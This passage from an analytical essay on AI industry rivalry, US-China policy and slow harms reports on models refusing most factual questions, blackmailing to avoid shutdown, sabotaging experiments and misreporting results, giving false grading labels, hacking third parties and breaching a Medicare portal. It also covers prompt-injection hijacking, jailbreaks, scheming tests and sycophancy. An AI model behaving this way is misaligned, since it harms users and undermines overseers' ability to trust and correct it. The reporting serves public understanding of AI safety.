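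This is a good argument for having a lead, but it doesn't show which rules to drop, because that depends on how much of the lead each rule would use up. A disclosure law like SB 53 takes some staff time and could hardly delay a developer by eight months. A licence that kept every new model off the market for half a year might use up most of the lead. OpenAI counted the state bills but did not estimate how long any of them would delay a model. Anthropic's combination of chip controls and safety testing is at least consistent, since slowing Chinese developers gives American ones more time to be careful.

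### American tests of Chinese models

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published the evaluation that the Action Plan had asked for. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones (three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic) on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

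The security results were more striking. In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for a user. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on the American frontier models. In simulations, the hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets round a model's training to refuse, the DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

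Jailbreaking gives a determined attacker little that open weights don't already provide, so the jailbreak figure matters more to a company that offers a chatbot to the public. The hijacking figure matters to ordinary users, who may not know which model reads their email.

In spring 2026 CAISI tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on nine benchmarks in cyber, software, science, reasoning and mathematics. CAISI (2026) combined the results with a method from school testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

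1 / (1 + e^(δⱼ − θᵢ)).

The testers fitted the values to the results and converted them to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 would therefore have about a 93 per cent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time.

DeepSeek's own results showed V4 matching American models that were about two months old, while CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The difference came largely from the choice of tests. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on a public science benchmark, and V4 did nearly as well as GPT-5.5 in mathematics. But V4 solved only 44 per cent of a private set of programming tasks, against 78 per cent for GPT-5.5. CAISI had fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which V4 did badly. CAISI's evaluation gives customers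 choosing a model a useful correction to a developer's advertising.

The evaluations also served trade policy. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, introduced the first one by saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The testers measured how often models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, and DeepSeek's did so four times as often as the American ones. This is a fault for anyone who asks about Chinese politics, but an office told to look for foreign influence was more likely to find Chinese bias than American bias.

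CAISI's evaluations have not favoured American products on every measure, whereas I would expect a purely political exercise to do so. In 2025 CAISI reported that one American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, but in 2026 it reported that DeepSeek was cheaper than the most competitive American model on five of seven benchmarks.

A purely political office would have had little reason to publish the second figure.

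Congress has been more openly concerned with industry. The House committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months asking why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. They found that the models are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and that no American open-weight model competes on both price and performance. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Anysphere used Chinese models for customer assistance, programming and taking inventory. The committees' first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative.

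Their report also describes harm to people outside the industry. In the autumn of 2026 someone broke into several large South Korean banks, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Americans whose records pass through a Chinese model usually have no way to know it. An inventory of the models companies use would help these people whatever country the models came from.

Chinese commentators see the security claims as a pretext. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) translates a report in which the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommended that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese release. In their introduction, the Chinese editors say such claims of a threat serve to lobby the American government to suppress China. They may be right about the motive, but anyone can check the hijacking results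 by downloading the DeepSeek models and repeating the tests.

### The copying accusations

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. The House Homeland Security Committee says federal investigations have found that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fake accounts to copy American models' abilities.

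DeepSeek answered part of the charge in a paper on R1 that *Nature* published in September 2025. The company said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. This could explain some resemblance between DeepSeek's models and OpenAI's. The paper does not address Anthropic's later claim about fake accounts, which only Anthropic's own records could settle.

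In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over copying. Trade researcher Zhou Mi responded in *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, saying that the threats reflected American anxiety and would complicate technological cooperation. Zhou was commenting on American motives and did not address the evidence.

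The accusations mainly concern harm to the developers themselves. Anthropic also argues that a copied model may gain the original's abilities without its safeguards. The 94 per cent jailbreak rate fits this argument, but a model developed without copying could have the same rate if it had received little safety training. The remedies under discussion, sanctions and tighter export controls, would protect American developers' revenue more directly than they would protect chatbot users.

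OpenAI's position also looks awkward given its request to train on other people's copyrighted work. The cases differ because a customer who uses fake accounts breaks an agreement they accepted, whereas an author whose book ends up in a training set never made one, though the author might not consider that much of a defence.

If the accusations are true, they weaken the idea that Chinese developers are independent. A model trained on Claude's answers may repeat Claude's mistakes, and a user who checks one against the other would then be wrongly reassured.

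### Chinese rules and promises

China has gone further than the American federal government in regulating how AI products affect the public. Since September 2025, its rules have required visible labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video that might mislead people, and hidden labels in the files. Social media platforms must look for the hidden labels and warn users about content that appears to be AI-generated. The rules also forbid maliciously removing or forging labels.

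In its 2025 submission, Google preferred voluntary standards and pointed out that motivated people can remove labels. China's compulsory labelling could still help a good deal if most misleading content comes from people who don't bother to remove the label. Researchers could study how much removal matters by comparing the amount of unlabelled AI content on Chinese and American platforms.

In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human personalities and form emotional bonds with users. Companies would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, have a human take over when someone talks of suicide, and watch for signs of dependence, which can build up slowly. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use emotional companions.

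The same draft required chatbots to respect "core socialist values". A company that must monitor its users' emotions will also hold information that a government may want. Legislators elsewhere could copy the two-hour reminder without the values requirement or the monitoring. They should be more careful about copying the monitoring, since a system that detects despair has to examine private conversations.

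Chinese companies have also made safety promises similar to those of Western companies. Zhipu signed the international commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a domestic pledge that covered safety teams, testing by simulated attackers, data security and transparency. The pledge resembles the Seoul text, which suggests that ideas about safety had spread between countries. Signing does not show that the companies kept their promises, and CAISI's hijacking results nine months later suggest that DeepSeek either missed many weaknesses in testing or released its models despite finding them.

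It is harder to show that either country's regulators learned from the other's. California passed a law on companion chatbots two months before the Chinese draft appeared. Like the draft, the law requires a procedure for suicidal users and reminders to take breaks, though its reminders are for minors. Chinese regulators could have borrowed from California, but regulators who read about similar deaths and complaints could also have arrived at similar rules on their own. Companies have copied one another's products much more visibly, as when OpenAI returned to open-weight models after DeepSeek's success.

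### Contacts between the governments

By September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had changed how they talked about international competition. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei asked the UN Security Council for global cooperation on safety. Altman wanted international standards, fast reporting of incidents and secure channels for sharing them, and said that beating other companies was no reason for rash decisions. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI, and cited the country's lead over China.

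Two days after the Security Council meeting, during Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred name for the technology, "super intelligence". The companies probably deserve little credit for the agreement, because Reuters had reported in July that the two governments planned to hold talks on AI in September.

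In November Bessent said a meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models. This could be more useful than either side's published evaluations, since testers who exchange methods can find faults in their own country's models as well as the other's. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Three days later the House committees published their report, recommending penalties for copying and help for American open models.

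An incident channel suits events such as a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. It is less suited to growing dependence on chatbots, because no single day's events would give either government a reason to send an alert.

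## Rivals as critics and testers of one another's models

The American and Chinese governments were still working out how to share testing methods in November 2026, but two competing developers had tried something similar in 2025. That June and July, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, and both published the results on 27 August. Each company had expert staff, tests the other had not designed, and permission to run them on the other's models. If competitors can find one another's errors, they should have done so here.

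### The exercise of 2025

Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The Claude models, o3 and o4-mini can reason, meaning they write out intermediate steps before they answer. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards so that the tests would show how the models themselves behaved.

OpenAI (2025) ran four groups of tests. In the first, the testers hid a password in a model's instructions and tried to talk the model into revealing it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores. In the second, the testers tried to jailbreak the models with 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways. The Claude models were weakest when a question was put in the past tense. When the testers asked which tactics for promoting racism used to be most effective, the Claude models listed some and noted that the information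 was for education. OpenAI's o3 mostly resisted past-tense questions but sometimes complied when the testers encoded the question as a string of characters.

The third group consisted of factual questions that the models had to answer without searching the web. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of them. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but also more made-up ones. For the fourth group, OpenAI had worked with Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, to design 13 simulated jobs that tempt an agent to deceive its employer. In one, the agent gets an impossible programming task and can pretend to have finished it. OpenAI ran each job 100 times per model. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least, and the two companies' models hardly differed overall.

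Anthropic tested models in simulated situations that invited them to help with abuse, flatter a user, commit sabotage or protect themselves from shutdown. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model appeared seriously misaligned, but that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to cooperate with abuse and gave detailed instructions for making drugs. An unofficial summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, adds that o3 behaved better than Opus 4 in most respects. Anthropic published a result that ranked a competitor's model above its own best one, which is fairly good evidence that it reported honestly.

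OpenAI also qualified a result that favored its own model, when it could have embarrassed its competitor by publishing only the raw scores. Its automatic grader scored Claude below o3 on the jailbreaks, but staff who read the answers found that it had often marked tactful refusals as failures. In one case, a landlord who despised babies, old people and disabled people asked what to tell prospective tenants instead of saying so. Opus 4 advised treating all applicants equally, and the grader counted this as a successful jailbreak. OpenAI concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap.

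### What each company learned

OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's results on abuse and flattery generally matched problems it was already working on. It valued the confirmation and some of the stranger scenarios, but it didn't report any fault that had surprised it. Pride may partly explain this. But OpenAI had already published data showing that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to jailbreak than its reasoning models, so outsiders probably learned more from the exercise than OpenAI did.

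The most useful finding for Anthropic may have been that Claude Opus 4 often deceived without using any language associated with deception in its written reasoning. Developers read this reasoning to catch a model planning something it shouldn't, and the missing language made Opus 4's harder to interpret. When o3 planned to lie, it typically wrote this down explicitly. OpenAI could notice the difference because it knew o3 well and could compare the two models.

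Both companies warned readers not to make too much of the results. OpenAI had built nearly all the scheming tests by looking for weaknesses in its own smaller models, so the tests might miss weaknesses specific to Claude. Each company also knew its own models better than the other's and could not compare them exactly. ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* (2025) notes that the tests examined models' propensity for harmful action and did not estimate how often such actions occur in ordinary use.

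Timing limited the exercise more than any of this. Every model tested was already on sale, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 about three weeks before the results came out. The findings could improve later models, but they couldn't have delayed the release of any of these. The tests were also too short to detect harm that develops slowly, because they used single conversations and simulated tasks.

### Attempts to go further in 2026

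The two companies do not appear to have repeated the exercise, but The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September 2026 that they had negotiated over a second round. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* relays the draft terms of a legally binding agreement. Each company would have had access to the other's commercial models through the ordinary API, but not to unreleased models, and neither would have kept the other's data. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, cites a report that the companies abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons" after it reached the contract stage.

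One-sided testing has continued without any such agreement. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models from six developers for misconduct in simulated offices. The research group included staff of Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. A Google model that objected to an experiment secretly replaced the data file with zeros and reported a successful run. An OpenAI model helped a fictional company founder hide a $35,000 payment to himself from investors. The group published its transcripts, so Google and OpenAI could check the accusations.

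They also found that Claude models, when asked to label whether another model had followed instructions, often gave a false label if they learned that an honest one would help train that model to stop refusing. This is a problem because developers increasingly use models to grade their safety tests. Lynch and colleagues adapted some scenarios to particular models and ran most scenarios only 20 times per model, so they caution against ranking the developers.

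A competitor can also check a developer's published rules. Researchers from Anthropic's fellowship programme and Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company, generated more than 300,000 scenarios that forced models to choose between competing principles, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. Where models disagreed sharply, the researchers examined OpenAI's rules for its models and found contradictions and ambiguities. They needed no special access because OpenAI had made the rules public.

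### Contracts, secrets and liability

Developers' terms of service generally forbid customers to use a model to build a competing one. Collecting thousands of answers to test the safety of a competitor's model can look much like collecting them for distillation. At the start of August 2025, after that year's tests but before publication, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms. Anthropic promised to keep allowing access for safety tests, but a tester that depends on a competitor's goodwill has some reason to soften its criticism.

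Trade secrets are a further obstacle. Someone who tests a model thoroughly learns where it breaks and what it can do. Ehsan suggests that this harms the company immediately, while the safety benefit is spread thinly across everyone. He is guessing about why the deal failed, but his guess is consistent with how both companies have treated testers who don't compete with them. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted significant control over evaluators' publications because they worried about trade secrets.

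Elon Musk, who proposed something similar at a conference in 2026, said that if a developer released a model after a competitor had warned it of a danger, "the liability in that case would be enormous". An injured person could use the warning as evidence, which makes cross-testing useful to the public but gives a company's lawyers a reason not to ask for the warning. Ehsan concludes that voluntary cross-testing is unstable, because the first company to agree to it creates a paper trail that its competitors avoid. A law requiring everyone to take part would remove this disadvantage, though he also fears that two dominant developers could certify each other and keep smaller ones out.

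In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes the three companies' plan for a standards body without government oversight. Common standards could make tests easier to compare, but a body that depends on its members' agreement may be slow to criticise one of them.

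### The criticism of xAI

A developer can publicly criticize a rival's model without a contract between them. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, the report in which developers usually describe a new model's abilities, dangers and test results. The company had promised more openness than this at the Seoul summit a year earlier. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, quotes Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who called the omission "reckless" and asked which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, answered that it had tested for dangerous abilities, but he gave no results.

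Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal* quotes him as saying he had hesitated to comment "since I work at a competitor". His hesitation was sensible, because readers discount what a competitor says even when it is true.

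The criticism contained little new information. Anyone could see that the system card was missing, and users had already discovered that Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before it answered political questions, which Marks also complained about. He and Barak could add their knowledge of what other developers normally do before a release, which made it harder for xAI to present its silence as normal. They also risked little. Google and OpenAI had recently been late with system cards but had still published them.

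On 20 August, xAI published a short report on Grok 4's safety tests, six weeks after releasing the model, which had stayed on sale throughout. The complaints from competitors may have sped up its publication, but journalists had also been asking for the report, and xAI had meanwhile agreed to follow the safety chapter of a European code of practice.

### Musk v. OpenAI

A lawsuit, unlike public criticism, can force a competitor to hand over documents and its executives to testify under oath. Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and left its board in 2018. In 2024, when he owned a competing developer, he sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, accusing them of abandoning its original mission in order to make money.

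The evidence embarrassed both sides. In private notes from 2017, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, worried that it would be a lie to promise to stay a nonprofit and then become a company a few months later. Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist, testified in October 2025 about a 52-page memo in which he had accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" to his executives. He had written it for the board before it dismissed Altman in 2023. Sutskever also confirmed that the board had discussed a merger with Anthropic within days of the dismissal. OpenAI produced emails showing that Musk had himself wanted to control a for-profit OpenAI and had suggested attaching it to Tesla.

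These documents matter to anyone deciding how far to trust OpenAI's promises, and few would have become public without the lawsuit. But they mostly concern who controlled the company years ago, not how its models affected people. In May 2026 a jury rejected the suit, in which Musk had sought about $150 billion (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). OpenAI had already changed its plans in May 2025, when it agreed to leave its nonprofit parent in control after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had heard objections from charities and former employees as well as Musk.

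Other developers could not easily copy Musk's method. He could sue over the mission because he had donated to OpenAI in its early years, and a competitor without that history would need another legal claim. Competitors' claims usually concern their own losses. In a separate case, xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets, and the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge found xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take them. A win for xAI would not have made either company's chatbot safer for users.

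### Who made ten failures known

The table below lists ten failures from 2025 and 2026 and who first made each one public. The selection favours well-documented cases and deliberately includes different kinds of discoverer, so the counts do not measure how often each kind finds a fault.

| Failure | Who first made it known | What it took to find |
|---|---|---|
| An update made GPT-4o flatter users and endorse bad ideas, April 2025 | Users | Talking to it |
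| Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional supervisor to avoid shutdown, May 2025 | The developer | A simulation before release |
| Grok praised Hitler on X, July 2025 | Users | Reading its posts |
| Meta's internal rules let chatbots have romantic conversations with children, August 2025 | Journalists | A leaked document |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with harmful requests, August 2025 | A rival, Anthropic | Expert tests, with some safeguards relaxed |
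| Agents built on DeepSeek's models readily obeyed planted instructions, September 2025 | A government, the United States | Expert tests of downloaded models |
| Hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, November 2025 | The developer | Its own usage records |
| Grok turned photographs of real women and children into sexualised images, winter 2025–26 | Users, including women in the pictures | Seeing the images on X |
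| OpenAI and Anthropic models tried to hack third parties during British safety tests, 2026 | Outside evaluators | Tests of agents with internet access |
| An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare portal, June 2026 | Apparently the developer, about three months later | Probably records of what the agent had done |

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* describes the blackmail case, which the company had first reported in Claude Opus 4's system card. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the British testers counted 19 actions in which models tried to hack third parties. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of the Medicare breach until September. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but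 called the incident "completely unacceptable".

The last column suggests why rivals appear only once. Any user can see some of the faults, and a rival with a few dozen safety researchers will seldom notice them before millions of users do. Other faults are visible only in internal company records, which competitors cannot see. No competitor could have told Australians about the Medicare breach unless the agent had left traces outside OpenAI and the portal. Rivals have an advantage mainly with faults that take skill to find but no inside access. Government testers and independent evaluators look for the same faults and have no product of their own to sell.

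The table may still undercount rivals, because it cannot include private warnings between developers. In March 2025 members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. A private warning can get a fault repaired quickly, but people the fault has already harmed learn nothing from it, and outsiders cannot tell how often such warnings happen.

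### When a rival speaks

A developer gains most from publicizing a fault in a competitor's product when only that product has it, customers care about it, and they can check it for themselves. Suppose two developers have 100 business customers each, and one publishes a fault in the other's model. If customers think only that model has the fault, perhaps ten leave and six of them go to the critic. If they conclude that all such models have it, ten may leave each company and stop using AI altogether, which leaves the critic worse off. Grok's missing system card was the first kind of fault. Flattery is closer to the second, because Anthropic and OpenAI both knew that their own models did it.

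Fear of retaliation also discourages companies from publishing a competitor's faults. The competitor can be expected to scrutinize the critic's products in return, and the critic may lose the access it needs for further tests. If the critic learned of the fault from a former employee of the competitor, it could also face a lawsuit over trade secrets. A sufficiently alarming disclosure could also persuade legislators to regulate every developer, which would be good for the public but not necessarily for the critic.

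A developer may nevertheless disclose a shared fault when it can benefit from disclosing it first. Anthropic itself reported that Claude had resorted to blackmail in a simulation, and a month later showed that models from OpenAI, Google and others did the same in similar simulations. This made the fault look industry-wide and strengthened Anthropic's reputation for candour. Its test of DeepSeek's R1 likewise supported its request for government testing. These disclosures were useful to outsiders even though they suited Anthropic, much as Lindblom would have expected of a partisan.

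Professional habits can also make it easier to report a rival's faults. In 2023 researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities found that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat one word forever, eventually printed text memorised from its training data, including strangers' contact details. They told OpenAI at the end of August and published 90 days later. Computer security researchers have long given companies about that much time to repair a flaw, so the disclosure could be read as normal practice rather than an attack by Google. This custom works for a fault that one company can repair in three months, but it gives much less guidance to a researcher who suspects that every company's chatbot is slowly making its users worse at something. In that case there is no single company to notify and no repair to wait for.

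## Disagreements over jobs, emotional dependence and advertising

Executives of AI companies have argued publicly about slow harms, disagreeing over whether AI will take office jobs, whether a chatbot should play a lover, and whether it should carry advertisements. Journalists and regulators have no single incident to investigate in such cases, so a rival that drew attention to the damage early would help the public.

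### Forecasts about office work

In May 2025 Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years, and that unemployment might reach 20 per cent. In Paris the next month, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says (Fortune, 2025).

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks not jobs*, reports Huang's argument that a job's purpose involves many tasks and remains when AI takes over some of them. If AI makes those tasks faster, an employer can also take on work it previously had no time for, and may need more people. Huang's example is radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a study in which the number of radiologists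 grew by about 12 per cent between 2010 and 2022. Huang argues that faster scans let hospitals treat more waiting patients.

This works where there is unmet demand and people still have work that AI can't do. Radiologists have both, since they also advise other doctors and monitor patients. A junior employee who mostly drafts routine documents may have neither. Figures that end in 2022 are also weak evidence about the models that worry Amodei. He argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI replaces human thinking more generally and faster than earlier machines did, so the job losses could be larger and might last. He calls significant, enduring job loss a "decent possibility".

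Other executives are divided. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has made the same forecast as Amodei and expects it to come true in about 18 months, according to Fortune (2026). Sam Altman said in May 2026 that there would be no "jobs apocalypse". Quiroz-Gutierrez thinks Amodei has also backed away from his forecast, but Amodei repeated it in January 2026.

Huang and Amodei each have a commercial interest in the position they take. Huang sells chips, and he says everyone should use AI because they should worry less about AI itself than about losing their job to somebody who uses it. A forecast that AI will replace office workers also advertises what the product can do, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, describes Amodei's January essay as partly a marketing message. But Amodei has also suggested taxing AI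 companies to support people who lose their jobs, which would cost Anthropic money, so his warning is better evidence of independent judgement than Huang's reassurance.

Despite their quarrel, Huang and Amodei both expect AI to become smarter than humans soon and to change radically how people work, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain — Jensen vs. Dario* (2025). Neither proposes selling less AI to employers. Amodei wants governments to slow job losses with wage insurance and tax incentives for keeping staff, and he wants AI companies to steer customers towards new products instead of layoffs. He concedes that any competitive AI company will have to serve some customers who want to do the same work with fewer people. Lindblom described this constraint in "The Market as Prison", and here it limits an executive who thinks the harm is serious.

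### What the developers published about work

Anthropic began publishing its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, in February 2025. For the first report, it sorted more than four million conversations by the occupational tasks listed in a US government database. In about 36 per cent of occupations, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. In 57 per cent of the conversations, they worked through the task with Claude, and in the rest they handed it over. That September, Anthropic reported that businesses connecting Claude to their own software handed the task over 77 per cent of the time. This result is in slight tension with the company's statement that it encourages customers to do more with their existing staff.

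OpenAI released a study of about 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations on the same day as the September report. More than 70 per cent of messages were unrelated to work, and writing was the most common use among the work-related ones.

The argument with Huang can't have prompted the Economic Index, which began three months before Amodei's forecast. The shared publication date suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted to be authorities on the subject, and such competition may well produce more data. There is little sign that either company released anything it would otherwise have withheld. Huang argued from examples such as radiology, not from data that Nvidia had collected.

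Anthropic's usage data became more informative once outsiders combined it with payroll records, which no developer has. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University examined records covering millions of American workers. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones. The losses were concentrated in occupations where Anthropic's data showed people handing tasks to Claude, and were absent where people mostly used it for help. Neither source alone could have shown this link. Economists disagree about how much of the fall AI caused, since interest rates and earlier overhiring also affected young programmers.

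Even a generous developer mostly hears from its own users. Anthropic asked Claude users what they hoped for and feared from AI, and nearly 81,000 replied. A graduate who missed out on a job because a company bought Claude would have been included only if they also used it.

### The flattering GPT-4o

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please users by flattering or agreeing with them. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness at the request of someone pretending to have an eating disorder.

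OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the fault. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The company believes that this signal and other changes weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

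The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impression against the good results, and it decided to launch the update. After users complained, the company changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

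No competitor seems to have played a part in this. Outside criticism may have improved OpenAI's explanation. Willison (2025) had criticised the company's first statement as thin and welcomed the fuller account. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's personality block a launch.

Correction took only a few days because the change was sudden. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, and if each had made the model a little more flattering, users would have had no clear moment to object. The trial group's approval is also worrying because these users liked something that might harm them, whereas Lindblom's residents knew that losing their homes was bad for them. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, people attached to the older model protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within days.

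### Studies of heavy use

The best-known experiment on dependence appeared a month before the faulty update. The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to nine groups for four weeks. Each group used ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive voice, and discussed personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked. The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages.

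The assigned groups differed only modestly. Voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Outcomes varied more with time spent, and participants who used the chatbot longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less with other people. But they chose how long to use it, so lonely people may have used it more. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot. It gives good reason to study heavy use but can't establish that heavy use causes loneliness, and four weeks is short for studying a harm that may take years to develop.

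In a companion study, OpenAI analysed over three million conversations for emotional content and surveyed more than 4,000 users. Emotional use was rare and concentrated in a small group of heavy users. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that 2.9 per cent of Claude conversations involved emotional support or advice, and that companionship and role play together made up less than 0.5 per cent.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of its about 800 million weekly users, or roughly 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Two months earlier, the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself had sued the company. A lawsuit like theirs seems a more likely reason for the disclosure than anything a competitor did.

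### Companions and sexual content

The companies disagree more openly about whether their chatbots should offer romantic or sexual content. In July 2025 xAI launched Ani, a flirtatious animated companion that became more sexual as users kept talking to it. Weeks later, when Altman was asked to name a decision that had been good for the world but bad for OpenAI's growth, he said the company had not put a "sexbot avatar" in ChatGPT. In October he announced that verified adults could use ChatGPT for erotica from December, saying OpenAI wanted to treat adults like adults. The company then postponed the change. Suleyman said Microsoft would not offer such a service, and Anthropic's rules forbid sexually explicit content.

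Customers therefore have a choice that a united industry would not have given them. A parent can avoid Grok, and an adult who wants a sexual chatbot can find one. But the announcements included no evidence about how using a companion for a year affects people. Altman's remark in August came close to claiming that OpenAI was better than its rivals on a harm that develops slowly, yet OpenAI reversed its position on erotica within about ten weeks. Restraint is hard to maintain as a selling point if many customers want the product being withheld.

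### Advertisements in chatbots

The most direct attack concerned advertising. In January 2026 OpenAI said it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, and on 4 February Anthropic released four satirical commercials, two of them made for the Super Bowl. Their headlines included "Betrayal" and "Deception", and their tagline was "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash*). In one, a man asks how to communicate better with his mother, and his adviser offers some sensible suggestions before recommending a dating site for meeting older women.

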